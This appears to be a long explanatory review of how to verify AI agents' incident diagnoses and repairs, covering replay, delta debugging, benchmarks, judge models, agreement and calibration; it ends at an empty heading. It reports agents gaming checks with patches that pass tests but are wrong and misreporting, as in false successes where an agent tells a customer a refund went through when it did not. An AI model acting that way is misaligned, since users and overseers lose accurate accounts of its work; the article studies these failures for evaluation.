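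Most organisations would first have to make their agents restorable. Ma and colleagues could not use published logs of failed runs, because messages alone don't contain enough information to restore an agent's state. They had to collect new failures with checkpoints, and they report that adding checkpoints to two agent frameworks took considerable engineering. If an agent sends real emails or moves real money, restoring its state doesn't undo those actions, and a replay must not repeat them. Shah excludes tools with such side effects and uses imitations instead.

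The shop could attempt something similar for its slow checkout if it had a copy of the database from before 14:05 and a recording of customers' requests. Engineers could play the recording on a test system four times: with neither the new payment version nor the backup, with each of them alone, and with both. If checkout slowed in both runs with the backup and in neither run without it, the agent's explanation would be wrong. Engineers should look first at the run with both, which acts as the placebo because it changes nothing. If checkout stays fast in that run, the test system lacks something that mattered, perhaps the slower disk or the load from the other services, and the other runs can't show what caused the incident.

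## Repair as a test of a diagnosis

A team that can't replay an incident can still fix the fault the agent named and see whether the symptom goes away. Many engineers treat a successful fix as proof. *OpsAgent* (2025) describes a case at Lenovo in which requests to an order-processing application failed for ten minutes. A group of AI agents blamed a full disk on one database machine. After a mitigation worked, the system stored the case as confirmed and learned from it, because the mitigation had "validated the diagnosis".

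The diagnosis was probably right, but the best evidence for it came before the repair, when repeated entries in the machine's log showed that no disk space was left. The repair was weaker evidence because adding disk space would have ended the failures regardless of what had filled the disk.

Debugging researchers have long used repair to test a diagnosis. Cleve and Zeller (2000), in *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing*, write that if a programmer corrects an error, tests again and finds the failure gone, this proves that the error was the cause. They argue that only an experiment can establish this, because analysing the original run can at most rule causes out. Their method, delta debugging, runs many such experiments automatically.

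### Narrowing down eight changes

Delta debugging needs a version of a program that works, a version that fails, and a test that tells them apart. It then looks for a small set of changes that makes the difference:

1. Split the changes into two groups and apply each group alone to the working version. If one group makes the test fail, discard the other and start again.
2. If neither does, split the changes into smaller groups. Try each group alone, then try everything except that group. Whenever the test fails, keep only the changes that were applied.
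3. Stop when removing any single remaining change makes the failure disappear.

Suppose a new release of a shop's payment service contains eight changes, and a test purchase has become too slow. Change 3 makes the service look up the price of each item separately. Change 6 removes the stored copy of the prices. Either is harmless alone, but together they cause hundreds of slow lookups.

| Test | Changes applied | Purchase | Changes still suspected |
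|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Fast | All eight |
| 2 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | Fast | All eight |
| 3 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | Slow | 3 to 8 |
| 4 | 3, 4, 7, 8 | Fast | 3 to 8 |
| 5 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | Slow | 3 to 6 |
| 6 | 4, 5, 6 | Fast | 3 to 6 |
| 7 | 3, 5, 6 | Slow | 3, 5, 6 |
| 8 | 3, 6 | Slow | 3, 6 |

Eight tests are enough to search the 256 possible combinations if we assume that every subset of a passing set of changes also passes. Under that assumption, tests 1 and 2 also show that neither change 3 nor change 6 is enough to cause the failure by itself, so the search ends with the pair.

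The method is harder to apply to real programs because many combinations of changes don't compile. Cleve and Zeller used it on GDB, a debugging program, after a 178,000-line update broke something. They divided the update into 8,721 separate changes and found the one responsible after 470 tests. Grouping changes to the same function reduced the number of tests to 97.

### The first bad commit

Programmers usually save their changes as an ordered series of commits. If each version builds on the one before, delta debugging becomes a binary search for the first version that fails. In the payment service, the version with changes 1 to 4 is fast, the version with 1 to 6 is slow, and the version with 1 to 5 is fast, so the search identifies change 6 after three tests.

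That result correctly shows that adding change 6 to the first five made the purchase slow under the test's conditions, but it doesn't show that change 6 contains the mistake. If the programmers had made change 6 before change 3, the search would have identified change 3 instead.

The search is also reliable only if the history switches once from working to failing and the code is responsible. Suppose the slowdown comes from a backup running during some of the tests. The versions tested during the backup will fail, the others will pass, and the search will still return a commit.

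A commit may also contain several unrelated changes. Kwok and colleagues collected some of DataTrace's pipeline incidents from public code, keeping a commit only if the symptom was present just before it and gone just after. This is good evidence that the commit contains a repair, but it doesn't show which change fixed the symptom.

### Chains of program states

A change in the code or the input can cause a crash many steps later. *Isolating Cause-Effect Chains from Computer Programs* (Zeller, 2002) extended delta debugging to the steps in between. In the paper's example, the GCC compiler crashed only if the program it was compiling contained the characters "+1.0".

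His tool ran GCC once with those characters and once without, and paused both runs at the same point. It then copied some values in memory from the failing run into the working one, let that run continue and checked whether it crashed. Halfway through, the two runs differed in 871 places, and 44 tests narrowed these down to a single extra addition in GCC's internal representation of the program. Shortly before the crash there were 1,224 differences, and 15 tests narrowed these down to a pointer that made a data structure loop back on itself.

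The result is a causal chain from "+1.0" to the extra addition, then to the loop, and then to the crash. Agents report similar propagation paths for microservices, but here an experiment supports each intermediate cause.

The chain also shows why a successful repair is weak evidence of where the fault is. Removing "+1.0" from the input, avoiding additions in the internal representation and breaking the loop would each prevent the crash. Zeller points out that these fixes are causally equivalent, but not equally useful to the programmer, who wants to prevent similar failures and keep everything else working. GCC's developers corrected a step that reused one piece of data where it needed two separate copies. To find that step, somebody had to judge which program states were intended, and no test could determine that.

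### Patches that pass the tests

Programs that repair code automatically have long produced patches that pass the available tests but are wrong. Researchers call a patch plausible if it passes those tests, whether or not it is correct. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015), Zichao Qi and colleagues studied three early repair programs and found that the great majority of the reported patches were wrong and amounted to deleting functionality. They also wrote a program that could only delete functionality, and it produced at least as many correct patches as each of the three.

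Agents based on language models write much better patches, but some patches still pass the tests without being correct. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, checked patches that three tools wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from Python projects. The benchmark runs only the test files that the human developers changed for their fix. When the researchers ran all of the developers' tests, 7.8% of the patches that had passed the benchmark failed. Using new tests written by a language model, they also found that 29.6% of the patches that had passed the benchmark behaved differently from the human fix.

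A patch that behaves differently isn't always wrong. The researchers inspected 77 such patches and judged 28.6% to be certainly wrong. They estimate that about 11% of all plausible patches were incorrect, which inflated the tools' success rates by about six percentage points.

One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a mathematics library. Creating a point with ordinary coordinates crashed with the message that imaginary coordinates are not permitted, but only when automatic evaluation was off. The tool's patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates when evaluation was off. The error disappeared and the tests passed, but the library then accepted points that really do have imaginary coordinates. The check had failed because, with evaluation off, the function that extracts the imaginary part returned something that always counted as true. The human fix tests explicitly whether the imaginary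 part is zero.

An agent can also reach a working patch without much understanding. In *AgentLens*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) examined 1,136 runs that produced a passing patch on the same benchmark. Software compared each run with other successful runs on the same task and gave low scores for repeated failed attempts, missing verification and disorderly work. It classed 10.7% of the runs as "lucky passes", with the share ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1.

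These figures describe how the agents worked, so they don't measure how often patches were wrong. Of the 122 lucky passes, 42 came from trying one edit after another until something worked, and 15 took an unusual but valid approach. Another 41, or 3.6% of all passing runs, were partial fixes that passed because the tests were too weak. Software assigned these categories too, so the 3.6% is an estimate.

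### Five incidents

C and Yashwanth, in *Executable Ground Truth*, apply the same kind of test to service incidents. In their benchmark, TraceRoot, an agent reads a system's logs and edits the faulty source file. A program then tries to reproduce the original failure from end to end, so the benchmark needs no judge model. The three models with reasoning switched on fixed all five incidents, and the three without it fixed one each.

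Five incidents are enough to separate very good models from very bad ones, but too few for finer comparisons. A model that could fix only 55% of such incidents would still fix all five about one time in 20. The three weak models failed mainly because they never finished, so their low scores may reflect trouble with ending a task more than with diagnosis.

### Repairs that work for almost any fault

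During an incident, engineers usually want the service back before they know the cause, so they use remedies that work for many faults:

- **Restarts** clear leaked memory, stuck connections and overgrown queues, and make programs reload their settings.
- **Rollbacks** undo every change in a release at once, and the real cause may go away in the meantime, as the backup did in the checkout incident.
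- **Added capacity** shortens queues, whether the extra load came from customers, a slow query or a faulty program that repeats its requests.

Benchmarks that score only recovery reward these remedies. According to *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026), the AIOpsLab benchmark passes a repair if every service is running afterwards, and ITBench passes it if the alert clears. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that a loop that just restarts programs can "solve" eight of ITBench's 18 repair problems. *MicroRemed* (2025) gives the agent a diagnosis report at the start and checks whether the system recovers, so it can't test diagnosis.

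SREGym scores diagnosis and repair separately. The agent first submits its diagnosis, which a judge model compares with the planted fault. The agent then tries to repair the system, and software checks whether the fault is gone and the service is healthy. Depending on the agent and conditions, repairs succeeded in 68–89% of runs with a correct diagnosis and in 22–62% of runs with a wrong one.

Clark and colleagues' figures can be turned around to find how often the diagnosis was right, given what happened to the repair. These are the results without added background disturbances:

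| Agent and model | Diagnosis right in all runs | Right when the repair worked | Right when it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 73% | 80% | 49% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70% | 84% | 46% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 62% | 70% | 31% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40% | 68% | 22% |

For Claude Code, a successful repair should raise an engineer's confidence in the diagnosis only from 73% to 80%. Some agents with wrong diagnoses may have worked out the right one during the repair, after seeing their first attempt fail. The table therefore applies to the explanation an agent gives before it starts repairing, and its final explanation may be better.

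Nearly half of Claude Code's failed repairs followed a correct diagnosis (last column). Qi, Luan and colleagues (2026) studied this gap on 302 planted incidents in *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* Even when a method named both the right service and the right type of fault, it chose an invalid repair in 39.5–62.0% of cases. For example, a method may correctly report that a service can't look up network addresses, then restart the service, which leaves the lookup broken.

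Sometimes even removing the true cause doesn't help. In one of SREGym's problems, a service gives up on a request after 50 milliseconds and retries up to 30 times. A brief overload of the processor makes requests time out, and the retries keep the system overloaded after the processor has recovered. Engineers call this a metastable failure. An engineer who correctly blamed the processor overload and stopped whatever caused it would see no improvement.

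### Harder checks on a repair

A successful repair is stronger evidence for a diagnosis when a wrong repair would rarely pass the same tests. Fu and colleagues designed Incident-Arena so that wrong repairs rarely pass. After the agent signals that it has finished, simulated customers keep using the system for three minutes while software measures errors and delays. The software also restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again, and checks that the agent made no forbidden changes.

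Ten combinations of model and agent program failed 1,948 of 3,000 trials. In 782 of those failures, the change was in place when the agent finished but didn't survive the restart or the next trigger. A check made when the agent finished would have missed these failures.

On Incident-Arena, trials passed 59% of the time when the agent took every action in the official solution and 5.5% of the time otherwise. A pass is therefore much stronger evidence of a lasting repair than a pass on a benchmark that a restart loop can satisfy. But Incident-Arena doesn't grade the agent's explanation, so it can't show how often agents made a lasting repair but explained the cause wrongly.

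A complete repair could also look like a failure. In 340 trials, the agent had taken every official action and passed the safety checks, but the service still performed badly. Sometimes a queue was still draining. More often the fault had left damage, such as duplicate records, that the agent never cleaned up.

### Faults that come and go

A repair is hardest to judge when the failure was intermittent to begin with. If a failure occurs in a share p of runs and the fix does nothing, then:

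Chance of n clean runs in a row = (1 − p)^n

Suppose a test purchase fails in 30% of runs. After a useless fix, five clean runs in a row have a chance of 0.7^5, or 0.17, so about one useless fix in six would look successful. Eight clean runs would still have a chance of 0.058, and nine bring it down to 0.040. Rarer failures need many more runs:

| Failure rate before the fix | Clean runs needed to bring the chance below 0.05 |
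|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 30% | 9 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |

The 0.04 is the chance that a useless fix would pass all nine runs. The chance that a passing fix is useless also depends on how many of the agent's proposed fixes are useless. If half are useless and the rest work completely, about 4% of those that pass will be useless. If 80% are useless, the figure is 14%.

Trying several fixes makes a false success more likely. If a test fails at random 30% of the time, an agent that tries five useless edits and runs the test five times after each has a 60% chance of seeing at least one edit pass all five runs. Even nine passes in a row can't rule out a partial fix, because an edit that only cut the failure rate to 10% would still produce them 39% of the time.

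All of this assumes the runs are independent. If a daily backup causes the failures, nine successful purchases in the same hour between backups provide little more evidence than one. A single successful run can also mislead the search for the first bad commit. If the failure rate is 30%, one run would mark a faulty version as good 70% of the time.

### Undoing the repair

A stronger test is to remove the fix and see whether the failure returns, because the failure may have stopped for some other reason while the engineers were working.

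In *Agent Mesh*, Shaikh, Bombarde and Pathak (2026) recorded 147 incidents on a platform where agents write and repair software. They call a diagnosis confirmed only if the failure came back when they reverted the fix, and they report that it did for most of the incidents. When they add an automatic check after an incident, they reintroduce the original problem to make sure the check catches it. They deleted two checks that nothing could trigger.

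The team also lists diagnoses that it later withdrew, including a claim that a service was publishing events twice, which measurements disproved. In another incident, the team used its diagnosis to predict the exact value that a failing test would report on the next run, and the prediction was correct three times. All of this evidence comes from one team investigating its own platform, but few teams publish their withdrawn diagnoses.

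If a failure is intermittent, its return after engineers remove a fix isn't enough to show that the fix worked. A failure that occurs in 30% of runs would probably reappear within nine runs even if the fix had done nothing. Engineers should therefore put the fix back and test again. A useless fix would get through two separate sets of nine runs without a failure only about once in 600 attempts.

Undoing a repair to see whether the error returns tests the repair more than the explanation. The wrong SymPy patch would pass this test, because the error disappears with the patch and returns without it. Nobody can undo a restart, because it erases the old contents of memory.

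The remaining step is to add the suspected fault alone to a working system. In the payment service, adding change 6 alone to the old version leaves the purchase fast until someone adds change 3 as well, so change 6 is not the whole cause. An agent that only removed and restored change 6 might conclude that it was, because the purchase becomes fast without change 6 and slow again with it.

The same step shows that the diagnosis implied by the SymPy patch is wrong. That diagnosis is that the check for imaginary coordinates shouldn't run when evaluation is off. In the version with the human fix, the check runs with evaluation off and ordinary coordinates cause no error, so running the check can't have been the fault.

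If engineers introduce the suspected fault alone and the symptom appears, they have shown only that the fault can cause it. A different fault may have caused the original incident, so they also need to see the failure return when they remove the fix. They would normally want to introduce the fault on a test copy, since few companies would let an engineer break a working service to check an explanation.

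## Language models as judges, agreement and stated confidence

Replays and repairs require a system that somebody can restore or change. The engineer who was told that the 14:05 deployment slowed checkout has quicker options. She can ask another model whether the explanation is sound, ask several models and see whether they agree, or ask the agent how sure it is. None of these gives her new information about the shop unless a model checks the disk metrics.

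### Judges with and without the answer

When the true cause is known, a judge model only has to check whether the AI's explanation matches it. This kind of matching works well for short answers. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to mark agents' answers to questions from eight benchmarks, and its marks agreed with those of human experts on 90–95% of a sample.

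Causal explanations are harder to mark. In *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026) had a group of AI agents diagnose 12 past incidents in the software of Volvo's driverless mining trucks. Two engineers and two judge models, all given the real fix, rated the top three explanations for each incident. One engineer accepted at least one explanation for nine incidents, and the other did so for only four. GPT-5.6 Terra did so for five and Claude Sonnet 5 for nine.

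The engineers agreed with each other on seven of the 12 incidents, and each judge model agreed with each engineer on at least seven. The judges therefore did as well as a second engineer, though that is a low standard. One judge, Claude Sonnet 5, had also written the explanations, and models can favour their own output. It accepted explanations in the same nine incidents as the more lenient engineer, so bias may not be why it accepted so many, but 12 incidents are too few to tell.

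### Confident endings

Without a known answer, a judge has to rely on how convincing the record looks. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tested judges on false success, where an agent tells a customer that a refund or booking went through but the database shows it didn't. This should be easier than judging a causal explanation, because the judge only has to decide whether something happened.

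Advani measured the judges by AUROC, which here is the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. The best result across five judge models and five prompts was 0.640, from a prompt that left out the agent's closing message. Giving the judges the full task specification didn't help, and the best result with it was 0.632.

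The judges seem to have relied on confident language. When Advani paired false successes with runs in which the agent admitted failure, the AUROC fell to between 0.18 and 0.30, so the judges usually found the honest run more suspicious. On a second benchmark, where the judges saw only a list of the agent's actions, they tended to treat long lists as a sign of success.

All five judges are now old, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Judges can also err in the other direction. When Naagarajan and Streif asked Mistral-Small-24B to judge the runs in SILENT-Bench, it called 99% of them failures, and its probabilities had an AUROC of 0.433. Successful and failed runs in that benchmark can end with the same polite hand-off. Newer judges probably do better, but they still can't check a database they aren't shown.

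A simple program that uses word frequencies scored 0.83 on Advani's first benchmark. It was trained on labelled runs from that benchmark, an advantage the judges lacked, and its score fell to about 0.7 when it was trained on airline requests and tested on retail ones, or the reverse. Advani also reports that when each flagged 10% of runs, the program caught 72% of false successes and the best judge caught 13%. This comparison is misleading because, judging by the published precision figures, false successes made up nearly half of the judge's test runs but about 7% of the program's. Even a perfect judge could have caught only about 21% of the false successes by flagging 10% of its runs.

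### What the judge gets to see

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) tests judges with planted errors. It covers eight types of clinical error in the runs of agents that work with electronic health records, and pairs each faulty run with a correct one. The judges needed the records system's actual replies to detect errors that weren't visible in the final answer. The agent's reasoning added little, and models specialised in medicine were not necessarily better judges.

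The same design would suit root cause reports, though nobody seems to have published such a test. A researcher could take a correct report about the backup, change one claim, and see whether the judge notices. For example, she could replace the overloaded disk with a memory shortage, reverse a link between two services, or move the start of the backup to after the slowdown.

These results suggest giving the judge access to the telemetry, because it will probably approve the agent's answer about the shop if it reads nothing else. If it can query the disk metrics, it might reject the answer, but it would then be conducting a second investigation. The judge also needs a clear question, since changing only the definition of the decisive step can change its verdict on a failed run.

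### When agreement is evidence

Suppose three judges each accept or reject an explanation, and each is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right in 0.7³ = 34.3% of cases and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%, so the majority is right 78% of the time. If they always err together, the majority is still right only 70% of the time.

The difference is larger when the verdict is unanimous. The middle row below shows the result if the judges share one verdict in 40% of cases and judge independently in the rest.

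| Errors | Majority is right | A unanimous verdict is right |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 78% | 93% |
| Shared in 40% of cases | 75% | 78% |
| Always shared | 70% | 70% |

Models can make the same mistake because they learned from similar data, read the same evidence, or focus on the same conspicuous anomaly. Three agents that read the shop's traces and its list of recent changes would probably all name the deployment as the cause. Getting the same answer from ten runs of one agent shows only that the answer is stable, since the agent may make the same mistake every time.

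Agreement means more when the investigators start from different evidence. If one agent saw only the database machine's metrics, another saw only the customers' requests and the job schedule, and both blamed the backup, a shared mistake would be an unlikely explanation.

Seegers and colleagues rank an explanation higher when more of their agents reach it. The agents, which they call analysts, investigate each incident by different methods. Only one analyst sees the suspected cause written on the ticket, so a wrong suspicion can't mislead the others. But all the analysts run on the same model and start from the same summary of the evidence.

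In eight of the nine incidents with an accepted explanation, two or more analysts gave the same accepted explanation. This is little evidence that agreement indicates correctness unless rejected explanations came from fewer analysts. In one incident, a truck with a reduced speed limit sometimes drove onto a forbidden drop-off because it had briefly gone too fast, which switched off its search for dangerous ground. Only one analyst worked this out, so the correct explanation ranked third. In another incident, the only explanation that both engineers gave top marks came from the analyst who had seen the ticket's theory.

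Agreement about failed agent runs has the same weakness, as ReplayRCA's comparison of consensus with successful repair showed.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Researchers summarise shared errors as an effective number of judges:

Effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical ones, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. They were unanimous on 319 questions and wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong.

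In another of Kohli's tasks, which is closer to diagnosis, the models had to choose the better of two explanations for an event. The models' majority answer was correct 88.7% of the time, and the best single model was correct 91.2% of the time. The correct answer in these tests was the one most of 100 people had chosen, so some of the models' shared errors may be reasonable disagreements with those people.

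Stronger models make fewer errors, but their errors overlap more. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, and the correlation between their errors was 0.56. If two judges are each wrong 8% of the time and err independently, both are wrong in 0.64% of cases. With a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong in about 4.8% of cases.

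Choosing judges from different companies made little difference, because the errors of leading models had a correlation of 0.42 across companies and 0.40 within Google. Adding five weaker open models to six leading ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But a more independent panel is not always more accurate. The majority vote of all 11 models was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a panel of just GPT, Claude and Grok.

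In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, even though each question had several wrong options. A majority vote of the 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports the same problem in numerical forecasts, where the average error correlation between three models was 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

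None of these tasks is root cause analysis, where the possible answers vary far more and two models should rarely name the same wrong cause by chance. But models are likely to share a wrong answer that looks plausible, such as a deployment five minutes before an alert. Disagreement is often more useful to an engineer than agreement, because if two agents give incompatible explanations, at least one is wrong and she knows what to check next.

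### Stated confidence

An agent's confidence is calibrated if, among the answers it calls 80% likely, about 80% are correct. To measure this, researchers sort answers into bands by stated confidence and calculate:

Calibration error = the sum over all bands of (share of answers in the band) × (gap between average confidence and share correct)

Suppose an agent states 90% confidence in 60 diagnoses, of which 45 are right, and 60% confidence in another 40, of which 24 are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 15 points in the first group and zero in the second. Weighting each gap by its group's share of the 100 diagnoses gives a calibration error of 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09.

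Agents usually do worse than this. Zhang, Xiong and Wu found calibration errors of 0.12 on simple factual questions, 0.45 on graduate-level science questions and 0.66 on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many subjects. Their models are no longer current, but *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that other agents' stated confidence consistently exceeded their success rate under all three methods tested. The paper suggests that agents tend to justify actions they have committed to, and concludes that the confidence scores can help rank answers but can't serve as probabilities without correction.

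Even the ranking may be unreliable. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the current step number. Averaging over whole runs also hid overconfidence that appeared only in the later steps, when an agent would normally give its diagnosis.

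Confidence scores can have a low calibration error and still not help an engineer decide which answers to trust. An agent that is right in 40% of incidents and always states 40% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. When Zhang, Xiong and Wu trained a small program to estimate confidence on Humanity's Last Exam, the calibration error fell to 0.03, but the program's AUROC for separating successful runs from failed ones was only 0.64.

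In the Kubernetes diagnosis system *ARGUS* (2026), software assigns a confidence label based on the share of tool calls that succeeded and the number of other sources, such as written procedures and similar past incidents, that contributed. Confident wording from the model can't raise this label. But the label reflects how smoothly the investigation went, so the shop's agent could have received a high one because nothing it tried had failed.

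### Calibrating on past incidents

A company can correct stated confidence if it has enough past incidents with known causes. An early attempt was Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *PACE-LM*, who tested explanations of cloud incidents in three steps:

1. Software retrieved about 15 similar incidents from a collection of 98,308.
2. GPT-4 judged whether those incidents gave it enough evidence to assess the new one, then rated the proposed cause.
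3. A formula fitted on 2,000 other incidents turned the two scores into a confidence.

The calibration error was between 0.05 and 0.08 for five versions of the diagnosing system. It was between 0.26 and 0.46 when the researchers used only GPT-4's rating of the cause, without the fitting. GPT-4 also decided which explanations counted as correct, by comparing them with the cause engineers had recorded. The confidence therefore predicts agreement with the company's records, which may be wrong. People who checked the explanations in the highest confidence band, 80% to 100%, found 86% of them clearly or very similar to the recorded cause.

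If an agent is right in 40 of 50 past cases (80%) in one confidence band, the 95% margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way. Reducing it to five points takes about 250 cases in each band, and few companies have thousands of usable incidents.

A large archive may also contain few suitable cases. *Diviner* (2026) points out that written reviews often mix what engineers knew during the incident with what they learned later, that telemetry expires, and that some incidents never get a definite cause. A fair test must give the agent only the information that was available during the incident. Incidents with known causes are probably also easier to diagnose, so an agent that is right about 80% of them may be right less often about the incidents where an engineer most needs to know the cause.

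### Whether calibration transfers

Calibration can carry over to similar tasks but fail badly on different ones. A program that Zhang, Xiong and Wu trained on simple factual questions had a calibration error of 0.07 on questions that combine several facts, slightly lower than that of a program trained directly on those questions. Another program, trained on multiple-choice questions, had an error of 0.50 on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 0.03 for one trained directly on that exam.

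Calibration can also change when the model changes. Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, studied a program that watches a coding agent and predicts whether it will succeed. After training on some agents, the program's calibration errors on any two new ones were usually within two to four points of each other. But it overestimated GPT-5 mini's chance of success by about 14 points and Claude Opus 4.6's chance of failure by about 11, and both errors persisted across several checks. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) also found that learned confidence carried over between training stages of one model but could become less reliable after larger changes.

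In these studies, a separate program estimated the confidence, so the findings may not hold for the confidence an agent itself states. Still, a company that has calibrated its diagnostic agent should test it again after changing the model or when new kinds of incident appear.

### An agent's account of its own mistake

Suppose that, after the failed flight change, someone asks the agent why it changed the ticket, and it answers that its notes listed the change as free. The answer may be true, but the agent writes it afterwards from a transcript that any other model could read. If a model that took no part in the run gives the same explanation, the agent's answer is not evidence that it has inside knowledge of why it acted.

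Reasoning written before an action can mislead too. In Advani's data, 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's failures were false successes, the highest share of any model on the customer-service tasks. Its written reasoning tended to include arguments that the requested action should have worked, but no check of whether it had.

A tester can find out whether a stated reason mattered by removing it. In the flight run, she would restore the state just before step 6, when the agent changes the ticket. She would replace every statement that the change is free with neutral text of the same length, let the agent continue ten times, and compare the results with ten placebo replays. If the agent changes the ticket in nine of the placebo replays but only two of the replays without those statements, the belief that the change was free probably drove the action. If the counts are nine and eight, the agent's account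 is probably wrong or incomplete, and the agent may change any ticket once the customer agrees.

Removing only the note at step 4 would be a poor test, because the agent repeats the claim to the customer at step 5. The test can also miss a real reason if a second reason would have been enough on its own, as with the two jobs that could each saturate the disk. Even if the agent's account passes, it doesn't explain why the agent misread the fare rules in the first place.

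## How people review causal explanations

The shop's agent only recommended a rollback, and engineers read its explanation, believed it and acted on it. Companies usually rely on this kind of human review to catch wrong diagnoses, but nobody seems to have published an experiment in which on-call engineers judged a mix of right and wrong AI diagnoses. The closest evidence comes from studies of programmers looking for bugs, engineers rating suggestions about incidents they had already solved, and people judging AI answers to exam and quiz questions.

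### Programmers looking for a bug

In *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?*, Parnin and Orso (2011) gave 34 graduate students two faulty Java programs and half an hour for each. One was a Tetris game in which square blocks rose when the player tried to rotate them. The other, NanoXML, which reads structured text files, wrongly reported a mismatched tag. Some students had a tool that compares failing runs with passing ones and ranks each line of code by how suspicious it is.

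The tool helped only the strongest students, and only on the easier task, Tetris. In the main experiment, they finished it in just under nine minutes with the tool and in about fourteen and a half without it. The tool made no significant difference on the NanoXML task. In a follow-up with ten students, Parnin and Orso moved the faulty line from 83rd to 16th place in the NanoXML list and from 7th to 35th in the Tetris list. Neither change had a significant effect, although ten people are too few to rule one out.

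The students jumped around the list rather than working down it in order, and many reported sometimes scanning it for a line that would confirm what they already suspected. Of the ten students in the main experiment who clicked on the faulty line, nine carried on using the tool, for another ten minutes on average. This is a problem for scores such as Acc@k, which reward a method for ranking the true cause highly, because a person can look at the cause and not recognise it.

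Professionals do better when they can experiment. For *Where Is the Bug and How Is It Fixed?* (2017), Böhme, Soremekun and colleagues paid 11 professional programmers and one researcher to debug 27 real errors in the widely used command-line programs find and grep. Each participant received a bug report, the code and a failing test. On average, about 85% of participants gave essentially the same diagnosis of an error. Those who gave a different one were less confident, at 2.4 on a five-point scale compared with 3.7.

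Böhme and colleagues treat the shared diagnosis as ground truth for a benchmark. That seems reasonable for these bugs, because the participants could run the program as often as they liked and check their diagnosis against its behavior. Engineers who agree about an incident after reading the same dashboard have much less evidence for their diagnosis.

The participants' repairs were worse than their diagnoses. Of 290 patches, 282 made the failing test pass but only 182 passed code review, so at least 35% of the patches that passed the test were wrong. Most of the wrong patches broke something else, and 19 removed the symptom without fixing the cause. A passing test is therefore weak evidence that a repair is correct, whether a person or a program wrote it.

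### Debugging with an AI's explanation

People can like an explanation even when it doesn't help them debug better. *Beyond the Traceback*, a 2026 experiment, gave programmers Python error messages that a language model had rewritten. The programmers found the new messages more readable and less demanding, but did not fix significantly more bugs, work significantly faster or need fewer attempts. *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025) compared programmers with and without a language model. Nobody with the model finished the hardest task, and the paper says its results do not make a strong case for AI help.

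Explanations that report real experiments have done better. *Explainable Automated Debugging via Large Language Model-driven Scientific Debugging* (2023) describes AutoSD, a system in which a language model proposes a hypothesis about a bug and an experiment to test it, such as reading a variable's value at a certain line. A debugger runs the experiment, and the model draws a conclusion from the result. Fourteen students and six professional developers judged whether patches were correct, with and without these explanations.

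The explanations raised reviewers' accuracy on five of the six real bugs, including two where the patch was wrong, without slowing them down. For one of those wrong patches, AutoSD had failed to confirm any of its hypotheses, and the weak explanation probably made reviewers suspicious. On one of the artificial bugs, accuracy fell because some reviewers accepted the reasoning with little scrutiny. Twenty people and 12 bugs are a small sample, but the result suggests that explanations help most when they show readers the tests and their results.

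People's stated trust in an AI is a poor guide to how often they follow it. Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, asked 34 people with programming experience to accept or reject real code changes after seeing an AI's recommendation. Participants reported the most trust when the AI gave comments and also explained specific lines (3.99 out of 5), and the least when it gave only a verdict (3.41). But they followed the AI most often when it gave comments without line explanations, in 89% of cases, compared with 77% when it gave both and 67% when it gave only a verdict. The difference between 89% and 77% could be due to chance.

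The recommendation in that experiment always matched the project's actual decision, so the results can't show whether explanations help people catch a wrong recommendation. Gao and colleagues leave that question for future work.

Field studies with on-call engineers have a similar gap. D'Antonio and Xie (2025), in *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, followed eight engineers at Amazon Web Services for 17 weeks while an agent commented on 232 incident tickets, typically within 36 seconds. The engineers praised the agent and wanted to keep it. The study measured how long tickets stayed open but not whether the agent's first assessment was right. It had no comparison group, and the weekly average time open for tickets from automatic alarms ranged from less than a day to almost 13 days, so the agent's effect on speed is also unclear.

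### Engineers' ratings of AI root causes

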